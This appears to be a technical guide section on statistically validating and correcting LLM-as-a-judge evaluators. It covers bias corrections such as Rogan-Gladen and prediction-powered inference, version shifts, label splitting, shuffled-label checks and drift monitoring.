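Human labels go out of date and cost money to replace, so some teams use outcomes after deployment as labels instead. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge at Meta that grades code changes written by an AI agent. The labels record whether each change was merged into the codebase or abandoned. A language model reads the cases where the judge disagreed with the outcome and rewrites the judge's prompt.

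These labels are noisy because a team may abandon good code, for example when it duplicates another change. A second model, the teacher, reads each training example with its outcome and discards labels that it can't explain from what the judge will see. When Shahidi and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels at random, the teacher's filtering reduced the share of wrong labels from 24.9% to 20.4%. It discarded 13 of 24 merged changes that the researchers had relabelled as abandoned. But it kept 19 of 22 abandoned changes relabelled as merged, so the judge can still learn wrong labels for bad code that looks good.

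The researchers tested the retuned prompt on 17 recent changes that they had not used for tuning or selection. It gave the right verdict on 13, compared with 10 for the old prompt. On 16 changes from an older version of the agent's workflow, it was right on only 8, compared with 12 for the old prompt. The results fit the idea that a judge works best on the kind of material used to tune it, but each difference is only three or four changes.

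Outcome labels also create a new form of circularity. Once engineers can see the judge's verdicts, those verdicts may influence which changes they abandon, so the next set of labels would agree with the judge partly because its verdicts helped produce them. Shahidi and colleagues checked for this in a larger set of 43 changes, which included some used to select the prompt. The 36 that predated the judge's use in the workflow showed an even larger improvement. This supports the reported result but does not rule out circularity in later refits, and the researchers leave an independent audit of the labels to future work. Without such an audit, rising agreement could mean that the judge has become better at identifying good code, or only at predicting what the team will do. A team could reduce the problem by hiding the verdicts on a random share of changes and refitting on those alone.

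### Comparing scores from different versions

Refitting a judge changes the scores even if the graded systems stay the same. Suppose the retailer's new judge is better than the old one, with sensitivity up from 90% to 95% and specificity up from 60% to 80%. The formula for pass rates gives these results for three unchanged chatbots:

| Answers that are really good | Old judge's pass rate | New judge's pass rate | Change |
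|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| 75% | 77.5% | 76.25% | −1.25 points |
| 90% | 85% | 87.5% | +2.5 points |

If the team scored last year's chatbots with the old judge and this year's with the new one, it could mistake a change in the judge's scoring for a change in the chatbots' quality. The simplest fix is to save last year's answers and score them again with the new judge. Both years' scores then come from the same judge, although its errors may still differ between chatbots.

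Re-scoring everything can be expensive, so a team may instead have both versions score a smaller, fixed set of saved answers (an anchor set) and use the differences to convert old scores. The table shows how this can go wrong. If 75% of the anchors are good answers, the average shift is only 1.25 points, and the two versions look almost interchangeable. The team should therefore compare the versions separately on good and bad anchors.

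In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) replaced open models used as judges with their successors and found three kinds of change. The judges scored research proposals from a fixed set of 348, using the same prompt.

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. A conversion can correct the average in a case like this.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, and more lenient on the strongest third, by 0.43. Proposals changed places, and no conversion of the old scores can recover the new order, so the team has to score them again.
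- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals outside the anchor set the same score, although its written comments still differed from one proposal to the next. A team should not use that version for this task.

Zhang and Yang recommend scoring an anchor set before switching models, to find out which kind of change has occurred. This takes about 200 model calls. They chose their thresholds after seeing much of the data, but then tested them on two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and by 0.73 on a larger set of proposals. A conversion fitted to the anchors reduced disagreement about which proposals passed, from 33% to 19%. The anchors correctly showed that scores needed converting, but the conversion was a poor substitute for re-scoring.

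Some of the difference between versions is noise. Replacing Qwen 3.5 with Qwen 3.6 changed 37% of the proposals in the top 30%, but running the same version twice changed 25%. A team should therefore score the anchors twice with the old judge before it attributes a change in ranking to the new one.

An anchor set also becomes outdated as the systems change. At each refit, the team can add some current answers and score them with both the old and new versions of the evaluator, while keeping enough old anchors to connect the new scores to earlier ones.

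## Correcting an evaluator's scores with human labels

A judge's pass rate depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the share of answers that are really good. A team that has measured sensitivity and specificity can therefore work backwards from the pass rate to the true share:

true share good = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is using an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is Youden's J.

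Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.70, and it grades a chatbot that is right 30% of the time. The judge passes 85% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so the raw pass rate is 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 46.5%. The formula corrects this to (0.465 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.55, or 30%.

If the team instead measures the judge on the labels it used for tuning, the two rates might come out as 0.92 and 0.85. The formula then gives (0.465 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.77, or about 41%, which removes only a third of the error. Inflated rates also understate differences between systems. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would have a raw pass rate of 79.5% and a corrected rate of 84%, so a true gap of 60 points would appear to be 43 points.

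### The cost in precision

Rates measured on fresh labels are still estimates, and dividing by J magnifies their sampling error. If the retailer's judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%, and passes 70% of one chatbot's answers, the corrected figure is 60%. The team measured sensitivity on 150 good answers and specificity on 50 bad ones, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±12 points, however many answers the judge has graded. More than three-quarters of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, because only 50 of the labelled answers were bad. With 100 of each, the interval would be about ±10 points.

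In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give a formula for confidence intervals around corrected scores. They also suggest labelling a small pilot set, then choosing the mix of good and bad answers that narrows the interval most. They tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. Over 100 random splits of the data, the correction brought the average bias in six models' win rates close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

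A team could instead have people grade the chatbot's answers. For the retailer's chatbot, 200 staff labels on its own answers would give an interval of about ±7 points, much narrower than the corrected judge's. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than the same number of human grades. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval. With a weaker judge, the correction saves labels only if the team can use the same error rates for many systems.

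### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, corrects the average score without estimating sensitivity and specificity:

estimate = average evaluator score on unlabelled answers + average of (human label − evaluator score) on labelled answers

On the retailer's 200 held-out answers, the judge passed 77.5% and staff passed 75%, so the average gap is −2.5 points. If the judge passes 78% of the next 100,000 answers, the corrected estimate is 75.5%. The same formula works for marks out of ten.

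A variant called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the evaluator:

estimate = average human label + λ × (average evaluator score on unlabelled answers − average evaluator score on labelled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the evaluator. The best value for the retailer's judge is about 0.54. The table shows each method's precision for the four chatbots together, on the assumption that the 200 labelled answers are independent and the unlabelled pool is very large.

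| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Staff labels alone | ±6.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±9.9 points |
| PPI | ±5.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.1 points |

Rogan-Gladen does worse than the labels alone because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates, without using the share of labelled answers that were good. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples when the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same population. They also showed that no method can be more precise than PPI++ with the best λ for pass-or-fail verdicts.

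Even so, a mediocre judge saves few labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of labels needed falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the evaluator's scores and the truth. For the retailer's judge that fraction is 27%, so 200 labels combined with the judge's scores are as useful as about 274 labels alone.

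### Using one system's error rates for another

PPI requires human labels from the system whose score it corrects, because the average gap depends on the mix of good and bad answers. Suppose a new chatbot answers well only 40% of the time. The retailer's judge would pass 60% of its answers, and adding the old gap of −2.5 points would give 57.5%. Rogan-Gladen would give the correct 40% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same for the new chatbot.

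Lee and colleagues show that this condition makes reuse valid. The judge must be equally likely to pass an answer with a given true label in the calibration data and in the new data, but the share of good answers can differ. In a simulation, they kept the true share of good answers at 50% in the new data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration data. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while PPI was biased whenever the shares differed. They consider the condition reasonable because teams use the same judge and prompt on both datasets.

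But the same judge with the same prompt can still find one system's answers harder to grade. Fiedler gives the resulting error when a team corrects system A's score with rates measured on system B:

error = (share of A's answers that are good × difference in sensitivity − share that are bad × difference in specificity) / J for B

Correcting a judge's pass rate with old estimates of its sensitivity and specificity can make the result less accurate. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time, and the retailer's judge has a sensitivity of 80% on its answers instead of the earlier 90%, with specificity still at 60%. The raw pass rate is 68%, only 2 points too low. Correcting it with the old rates gives 56%, which is 14 points too low.

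Selecting answers with the judge can break the condition too. Suppose the judge has a specificity of 60%, meaning it fails 60% of bad answers. A chatbot writes four drafts and shows the customer one that the judge passes, if there is one. When all four are bad and the judge's errors are independent, the judge fails them all only 13% of the time (0.6⁴), so its specificity on those questions drops to 13%.

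### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler tested reusing a correction across models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. A third of the questions served as the calibration set. For the shared correction, Fiedler measured the judges' error rates only on Qwen 2.5 7B and applied them to Gemma 3 12B too, as a team might do when a new model arrives.

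Gemma answered 76.6% of the biology test questions correctly, and Qwen answered 71.8% correctly. But in the calibration set, Mistral Large had marked 99% of Qwen's right answers as correct and only 75% of Gemma's. The table shows Mistral Large's estimates of Gemma's lead.

| Method | Estimated lead (true lead: 4.8 points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
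| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The shared correction enlarged a difference that already pointed the wrong way, and the corrected interval still excluded zero. When two systems share the same rates, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, which was 0.38 in this case. With any judge better than chance, a shared correction therefore enlarges the difference without changing its sign. The other judge gave the same pattern, with a raw difference of −11.5 points and a corrected one of −21.8.

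Using error rates measured on Gemma's own answers did not help much, because J was only 0.09 for those answers. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead of Qwen but overstated the lead, probably because of an unlucky split. The error rates that Fiedler reports imply that Gemma got 193 of the 239 calibration questions right and Qwen got 163, a lead of 12.6 percentage points. PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled questions when the judge is this poor, so it reproduced most of that lead.

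Biology was the worst of the four subjects, but reusing the correction also failed in milder cases. On mathematics, the true difference between the two models was 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ gave differences of less than a point, and its intervals contained the true difference. On law, the raw comparison from Mistral Large was right only because two errors of almost 40 points cancelled out. The judge passed 72% of Gemma's answers when 33% were right, and 70% of Qwen's when 31% were right.

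Fiedler also ran simulations with a true difference of 5 points between the models. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. Even when J differed by only 0.05, the intervals missed the true difference too often.

As a check, Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, the difference in J, and the confidence interval for that difference. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against reuse. Reuse can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero, as in the mathematics comparisons, which passed this check but were wrong.

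Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would catch more problems, because changes in opposite directions can cancel in J. On engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma than for Qwen, and its sensitivity was 5.5 points higher. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the interval for the difference in specificity did not. The shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. For Mistral Large on mathematics, the interval for the difference in sensitivity also excluded zero.

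Any such check requires labels from every system, so checking reduces some of the savings from reuse. Fiedler suggests that once a team finds a judge stable across a set of models, it can share the rates in later evaluations of those models. A new model would still need its own labels.

### Correcting with the labels used for tuning

PPI has the same weakness as Rogan-Gladen if the evaluator was tuned on the labels that supply the correction. The chatbot in the earlier example is right 30% of the time and gets a raw pass rate of 46.5%. On fresh labels, the average gap would be −16.5 points and the estimate would be 30%. On the tuning labels, the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.92 and 0.85, so the judge passes 38.1% of the answers. The gap shrinks to −8.1 points and the estimate rises to 38.4%. If the judge had memorized every label, the gap would be zero and the "corrected" figure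 would be the raw 46.5%.

The interval also shrinks, because PPI calculates its width from how much the gaps vary, and a judge makes fewer mistakes on labels it was tuned on. With 200 labels, the interval in this example should be ±6.6 points, but the team would calculate ±4.9 and report a range of about 33.5% to 43.2%, which excludes the true 30%.

Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, simulated how reusing labels affects confidence intervals. They had 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled items, and fitted a model to predict the labels before applying a correction like PPI++. One version used the same 500 labels for both steps, and the other used cross-fitting, which scores each labelled item with a model fitted on other items. Coverage is the share of the 200 repetitions in which the 95% interval contained the true average.

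| Fitted model | True standard error, same labels | Reported standard error, same labels | Coverage, same labels | Coverage, cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial regression | 0.045 | 0.049 | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Decision tree, depth 5 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| Decision tree, depth 10 | 0.051 | 0.032 | 79.0% | 95.0% |
| Decision tree, no depth limit | 0.055 | 0.017 | 44.5% | 94.0% |

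Reusing the labels did no harm with the simple model. But the unrestricted tree could memorize them, and its reported standard error was less than a third of the true error. By analogy, choosing among a few prompts should do much less damage than fine-tuning on the same labels.

Cross-fitting made the intervals trustworthy, but the unrestricted tree, which had overfitted, still did not improve the estimate. The cross-fitted estimate had a standard error of 0.061, slightly larger than the 0.055 or so that the 500 labels alone would have given.

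### Cross-prediction, fold by fold

A team could avoid reuse by tuning on some labels and correcting with the rest, but each step would then have fewer labels. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use every label for both. With the retailer's 800 labelled answers to 200 questions, their method would work like this:

1. Divide the questions into ten folds of 20, so that each fold has 80 labelled answers.
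2. Set one fold aside and fit a judge on the 720 answers in the other nine.
3. Use this judge to score the 80 answers it has not seen, and all the unlabelled answers.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds, producing ten judges.
5. Average the ten judges' scores on the unlabelled answers.
6. For each of the 800 labelled answers, subtract the score it got in step 3 from the human label. Average these gaps and add the result to the average from step 5.

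The estimate is right on average because the retailer measures each judge's gap on answers it didn't use to tune that judge, which makes them comparable to the unlabelled answers. As in any split of its labels, the retailer needs to keep all the answers to a question in the same part.

Zrnic and Candès tested cross-prediction on three real datasets, using it to estimate deforestation in the Amazon, how income in California varies with age and sex, and the share of galaxies with spiral arms. Over 100 random splits of each dataset, coverage was close to the 90% target. The intervals were narrower on average than those from using the labels alone or from dividing the labels between fitting and correction. They also varied less from split to split. With 319 deforestation labels, the standard deviation of the interval's lower end was 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 2 for both alternatives.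 On the income data, dividing the labels gave wider intervals than using the labels alone, and cross-prediction gave the narrowest.

The method helps only when the predictions carry some information about the labels. In simulations where the inputs had nothing to do with the labels, using the labels alone gave the narrowest intervals. Zrnic and Candès also tried fitting one model on all the deforestation labels and correcting its predictions with the same labels. The intervals became narrower but contained the true value less often than they should. This shortfall was moderate and shrank as the number of labels grew.

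The estimate is unbiased whatever the fitting method, but the confidence intervals depend on a stability condition. As the number of labels grows, the predictions of each fitted model must approach those of an "average" model, obtained by fitting on many independent samples and averaging the predictions. The average model doesn't have to be accurate. Zrnic and Candès say that the condition is difficult to verify for complex models, so the case for using the method with such models rests partly on the coverage in their experiments, none of which involved a language-model judge.

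### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, call using the same labels for fitting and correction "double dipping", and replace the stability condition with a different one. For estimating an average, they require the fitted model's predictions to approach the true average label for each kind of item. They describe this as milder, but it may be harder for a judge to meet. If a judge has a lasting bias that isn't in the labels, its scores can stabilize without approaching those averages, which would satisfy the stability condition but not Lee and Kim's.

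They also allow a version that takes less computation, in which a single model, fitted on all the labels, scores the unlabelled items. The retailer would then run one judge instead of ten on its hundred thousand answers, but the estimate would no longer be exactly unbiased in small samples. They also propose fitting once, without folds, and widening the interval to account for reusing the labels. Their proof covers kernel ridge regression, a method of fitting smooth curves. They say the adjustment has to be worked out separately for each kind of model, and they don't provide one for language models.

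Ji and colleagues (2025) add a step that learns to convert the evaluator's scores into expected human labels. If humans label as good 60% of the answers that the evaluator scores 8 out of 10, the method counts each of those answers as 0.6. It divides the labels into three folds, one for a preliminary estimate, one for learning the conversion and one for the correction, and then rotates their roles. In large samples, the result is never less precise than an estimate from the labels alone, even if the conversion is poor. The step is useful mainly for evaluators that score on a scale, because PPI++ already does as well as possible with pass-or-fail verdicts.

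Like cross-validation, cross-fitting protects only the steps that a program repeats within each fold. Ji and colleagues treat the underlying evaluator as fixed in advance, so their folds protect the conversion but not any earlier tuning. So a prompt tuned by hand on all 800 answers needs a separate calibration set.

### Faults in the human labels

All of these corrections move the score towards what the human labellers would have said, so they carry over any faults in the labels. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human evaluation is the ground truth and that any disagreement between people has already been resolved.

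In the earlier example, staff wrongly pass 20 of 200 answers that sound confident. If they pass 150 answers in all, the true share of good answers is 65%, which is what a perfect judge would report. PPI would add the average gap of 10 points between the staff and the judge and report 75%. Rogan-Gladen would also give 75%, because it would count the judge's 20 correct rejections as errors. Labelling more answers in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

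## Dividing labels and checks across an evaluator's development

Suppose the retailer now runs six chatbots and wants a new judge. It can afford 600 human labels, enough to cover all six chatbots' answers to 100 questions. The table lists the steps in order, with a fault that each step can catch and one that it misses.

| Step | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the grading guideline on practice answers, then freeze it | Standards that shift during labelling | A guideline that asks for the wrong thing |
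| Label answers without seeing the judge's verdicts | Labels that copy the judge | Mistakes that people and the judge both make |
| Split the labels by question | Credit for remembering questions | Cues that appear in every part |
| Tune on one part and choose between versions on another | Versions that fit only the tuning labels | Luck in the choice between versions |
| Leave out one chatbot at a time | A judge that fails on unfamiliar chatbots | Future chatbots unlike any of the six |
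| Repeat the tuning on shuffled labels | Labels that leak from one part to another | Cues and faulty labels |
| Test the finished judge once | Inflation from all the earlier choices | Faults that the test labels share |
| Score optimized chatbots with a reserved evaluator | Answers that exploit the judge | Errors that both evaluators make |
| Label fresh answers after a change | A judge that has gone out of date | Problems that arise between samples |

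### Settling the guideline and labelling blind

People often work out what they want from an answer while they are grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a program that picked out well-known names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

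Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and doubt that more time would end it, because the criteria depended on the outputs people had seen. The sessions allowed at most 40 minutes for the task, so we can't tell from the study whether they are right. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes and discusses whether they were real drift or a response to the particular outputs shown. If people were responding to those outputs, their new criteria may not suit the next chatbot.

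The retailer can let staff revise the guideline while they grade practice answers from outside the 600, then freeze it. Staff should label the 600 in random order, so that any remaining drift in their standard affects all six chatbots about equally. They can also regrade some early answers at the end to check whether it changed. Kochelka and colleagues extended their guidelines whenever they met an unclear case, then reviewed all their scores against the finished version.

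They also hid the first judge's scores and the models' names while they graded. Seeing a model's suggestions can change how people label. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people assign themes to quotes from community discussions, some with a language model's suggestions on screen and some without. They scored GPT-4 using F1, which balances labels a model misses against labels it wrongly adds. Its average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who saw no suggestions, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

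Agreement between people rose too. All five annotators agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone, and with 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted. High agreement among annotators therefore doesn't show that they worked independently. Some suggestions may have improved the labels, and experts may be harder to sway than these crowdworkers were on a subjective task. But the suggestions didn't save time, so the retailer would lose little by hiding the judge's verdicts.

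### What to keep together

A held-out set tests how well the judge performs on material that wasn't in the tuning set. The retailer's judge will face new questions, so all six answers to a question belong in the same part. If the team assigned 240 of the 600 answers to the tuning set at random, about 92% of the test answers would share a question with at least one tuning answer. A judge could learn from the tuning set that most chatbots get a question about customs fees wrong, then fail the remaining answers to that question without checking them.

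In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers on 16 models' answers to the same questions, so they kept all the answers to each question in one fold. The labels in their final test describe whether the question was harmful, not whether the response was, so a classifier could score well by recognizing harmful questions and ignoring the responses. No way of splitting the data can fix this weakness.

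Splitting related rows between training and test data can greatly inflate an evaluator's measured accuracy. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained a simple classifier to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The paper's first version reported 84.5% accuracy. Each pair of replies had supplied two rows, one the exact negative of the other, and the random split had often put one in the training data and the other in the test data. Keeping each pair's rows together and correcting how the software shortened long conversations lowered accuracy to 61.5%.

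A second classifier, which labelled replies one at a time, had scored 21.75%, far below the rate for guessing. It tended to give each test reply the label of its partner in the training set, and the partner always had the opposite label. A surprisingly bad result can therefore also be a sign of a leak. Kirin recommends counting the pairs that appear on both sides of the split. The count should be zero. The retailer can also count the questions that appear on both sides.

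Splitting by pair does not expose every fault in a judge that compares answers. Another of Kirin's evaluators was right 94.9% of the time when the preferred answer came first and 19.2% when it came second. A team needs to test such a judge with the answers in each pair shown in both orders.

The right unit depends on what the judge has to handle:

| What will be new | What to keep in one part |
|---|---|
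| Questions | All answers to a question and its rephrasings |
| Chatbots | All answers from a chatbot |
| Annotators | All labels from an annotator |
| Later material | Everything after a chosen date |

It is easy to overlook that related questions can end up on both sides of a split. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) avoids this by grouping variants of a test question into families, then putting 18 families per subject in the development set and 42 in the test set. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) separates annotators in a similar way. It uses 25 splits, each leaving out all the data from a group of users, so that nobody's preferences appear on both sides.

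A team that has already split its data by row can split it again by the right unit and repeat the evaluation. According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a marked drop in performance means that the original split tested an easier problem.

The language model behind a judge may also have seen public questions before any tuning. *RewardBench 2* took about 70% of its prompts from unreleased conversations with users, and models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench. That drop doesn't measure how much familiarity helps, because the new benchmark also includes harder tasks and usually asks for the best of four answers instead of two.

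### Spending 600 labels

One reasonable division is 40 questions for tuning, 25 for development and 35 for the final test. The team tunes versions of the judge on the first part, chooses between them on the second, and tests the chosen version once on the third. The table shows the 95% margin of error for a judge that agrees with staff 80% of the time.

| Part | Questions | Labels | Margin, independent labels | Margin, correlation 0.3 |
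|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 40 | 240 | – | – |
| Development | 25 | 150 | ±6.4 points | ±10.1 points |
| Final test | 35 | 210 | ±5.4 points | ±8.6 points |
| Cross-fitting all labels | 100 | 600 | ±3.2 points | ±5.1 points |

The last column allows for some questions being harder to grade than others. If the judge is wrong about one chatbot's answer to a question, it is more likely to be wrong about the rest. With m answers per question and a correlation of ρ between the judge's results on them, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

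design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For six answers with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3, or 2.5. The margin of error grows by a factor of √2.5, from 5.4 to 8.6 points, and the 210 labels give about as much precision as 84 independent ones.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested this correction on real evaluations. In one, a model answered 100 mathematics problems made from ten templates, with ten variants of each. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 54% of the time. Qiu then widened the intervals by the square root of the design effect, using a correlation estimated from other questions. The widened intervals contained the true score at least 93% of the time on this and the other clustered designs. The correction worked less well for a score that counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

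The value of 0.3 is an assumption. Qiu found a correlation of about 0.74 between variants of a template and about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same repository. The retailer's final margin would be about 12 points at 0.74 and 6 points at 0.04. These correlations are for how well models did, not how well a judge graded them, so the team should estimate the correlation for its own judge from the tuning and development labels.

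The test would be more precise if staff labelled fewer answers per question and covered more questions. If they labelled two chatbots' answers to each of 300 questions, 210 test labels would cover 105 questions, and the margin at a correlation of 0.3 would be 6.2 points. But fewer questions would have labels for any given pair of chatbots, so comparisons between them would be less precise.

Cross-fitting gives the narrowest margin because every label serves as a test label once. With five folds, a program would tune on 80 questions and test on the other 20, five times. The result is the average agreement of five judges, but the retailer will deploy a sixth, tuned on all 100 questions. The five judges also share most of their tuning labels, so the true margin may be somewhat wider. Cross-fitting also rules out hand editing.

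A compromise is to cross-fit the 65 tuning and development questions and keep the other 35 for the final test. The team can then use 390 labels instead of 150 to choose between versions, and still measure the final judge once on questions that weren't used to tune or choose it.

The team should not report the development score, whichever division it uses. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an automatic search for better prompts for judging clinical notes. The search produced gains of five to seven points on the 20 consultations used to accept new prompts, but no gain on 47 held-out ones. The researchers had measured the original prompts on the held-out consultations before the search. They had decided to adopt a new prompt only if it did better there, so they adopted none.

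### Leaving out one chatbot at a time

The final test covers new questions but not new chatbots. To estimate how the judge would handle a seventh chatbot's answers, the team can tune it on five chatbots' answers to the tuning questions, then test it on the sixth chatbot's answers to the development questions. The team repeats this until it has left out each chatbot once.

Each chatbot has only 25 test answers, so the margin of error is about 16 points. The check can reveal a judge that fails badly on one chatbot, but would often miss a ten-point drop. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) applied the same idea to sources of data, with a system that learned which judges to trust for each item. When the researchers left sets of summaries out of training, the system performed well on three of the four sets and less well on the other, a difference that an average would have hidden.

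### Repeating the tuning on shuffled labels

In *The Same Analysis Approach*, Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018) proposed that imaging researchers run their whole analysis, unchanged, on data that should show no effect. In one example, an analysis of brain scans from 17 people seemed to distinguish left from right button presses across much of the brain within two seconds, sooner than blood oxygen could have responded. The same analysis, run 10,000 times on random numbers, gave significant results 33% of the time instead of the expected 5%.

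The cause was that each scanning run had 12 left presses and only 3 right ones. The averages for right presses were therefore noisier, and the classifier used this difference. With equal numbers of presses, the rate fell to 5.4%.

The retailer can adapt the method by shuffling its human labels:

1. Treat each question's six labels as a block, give every question another question's block, and mix the order within it.
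2. Keep the split as it was, and rerun the whole tuning program on the shuffled tuning and development labels, including the choice between versions.
3. Calculate kappa between the winning judge's verdicts and the shuffled test labels.
4. Repeat this about 20 times with new shuffles and average the results.

Kappa should average close to zero, unlike plain agreement. If the labels are independent, the average kappa over 20 runs on 210 labels has a standard error of about 0.015.

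Moving the labels in blocks keeps the labels for answers to the same question related. If the team shuffled all 600 labels freely, a judge would gain nothing from memorizing which questions usually get bad answers, so the check would not detect that the rows had been split at random.

Suppose the team mistakenly reports the development score of the best of 50 versions. With the labels shuffled before selection, every version's true kappa would be zero, but the winner's measured kappa would average about 0.18 if the versions' verdicts were unrelated and 0.08 if their correlation were 0.8. Shuffling the labels only for the final measurement would not reveal this inflation.

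Repeating the selection also sets a fairer standard for the real result. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), this raised the average score on shuffled labels by 0.044, and raised the score that only 5% of shuffled runs exceeded from 0.676 to 0.715. The paper notes that such a rise does not by itself indicate a fault, since selection within the training data is legitimate.

The shuffled-label check can't detect faults that the labels share, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything in the answers. If staff favour long answers, shuffling removes that preference from the labels, so a judge that rewards length falls to chance just as a good judge does. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), one classifier scored 0.793 on real labels and averaged 0.502 on shuffled ones. According to the paper, this does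 not rule out other leaks or confounding. Developers need the four cue tests to find a cue such as length, and better labels to find labelling mistakes.

The method also depends on automated prompt editing, because a person editing prompts by hand would soon notice that the labels made no sense and would not edit as usual.

### An evaluator reserved for final grading

If the retailer uses the judge to pick drafts or train a chatbot, it needs another evaluator for the final comparison. Nobody should use this reserved evaluator to select answers, filter training data or adjust prompts. Its errors should also differ from the judge's, and this difference may matter more than its accuracy. The team can measure both evaluators against the final test labels.

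*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains why a second evaluator doesn't replace a held-out set. A second evaluator can expose a chatbot that exploits a weakness in the original judge, but if it grades the old questions, it may miss that the chatbot has memorized cases. New questions can expose memorization even when the original judge grades them, but that judge still can't detect the exploitation of its own weakness.

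In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), GPT-5.4 supplied the training signal for several models, and two other judges then scored the results. For the Qwen models, both ranked the two training methods and the base model in the same order as GPT-5.4 on every benchmark, although the scores differed. This is good evidence that quirks specific to GPT-5.4 did not determine the order, though preferences shared by all three judges could have.

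Dietz recommends giving evaluators something that a language model could not guess from the question, such as a list of required facts written by people. Without it, the evaluation may only check whether two language models agree. A reserved evaluator loses its value if the team keeps revising its chatbots in response to the scores, so the team should use it only for final decisions.

### When to collect fresh labels

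A judge's agreement with people can fall even when nobody has changed the judge. Kleinkop and colleagues call this judge drift, and list changes in users' behaviour, company policy and the mix of cases as causes. *Who Drifted* (2026) distinguishes it from a change in the judge by keeping a set of items and their human labels fixed. A lasting shift in the judge's scores on those items must come from the judge. If agreement falls only on new answers, the material or people's standards have probably changed.

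| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version, provider or settings for the judge | Rescore the fixed set, and collect new labels if its agreement falls |
| New chatbot, or one trained against the judge | Label answers from that chatbot |
| New products, policies or types of question | Label answers to recent questions |
| Revised grading guideline | Relabel the fixed set and retest the judge |
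| None of these for several months | Rescore the fixed set and label a small recent sample |

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rescoring the fixed set even after a change in numerical precision and suggests quarterly checks for long studies. Running a downloadable model avoids unannounced changes, and *FIGS* (2026) gives this as one reason for its choice of judge.

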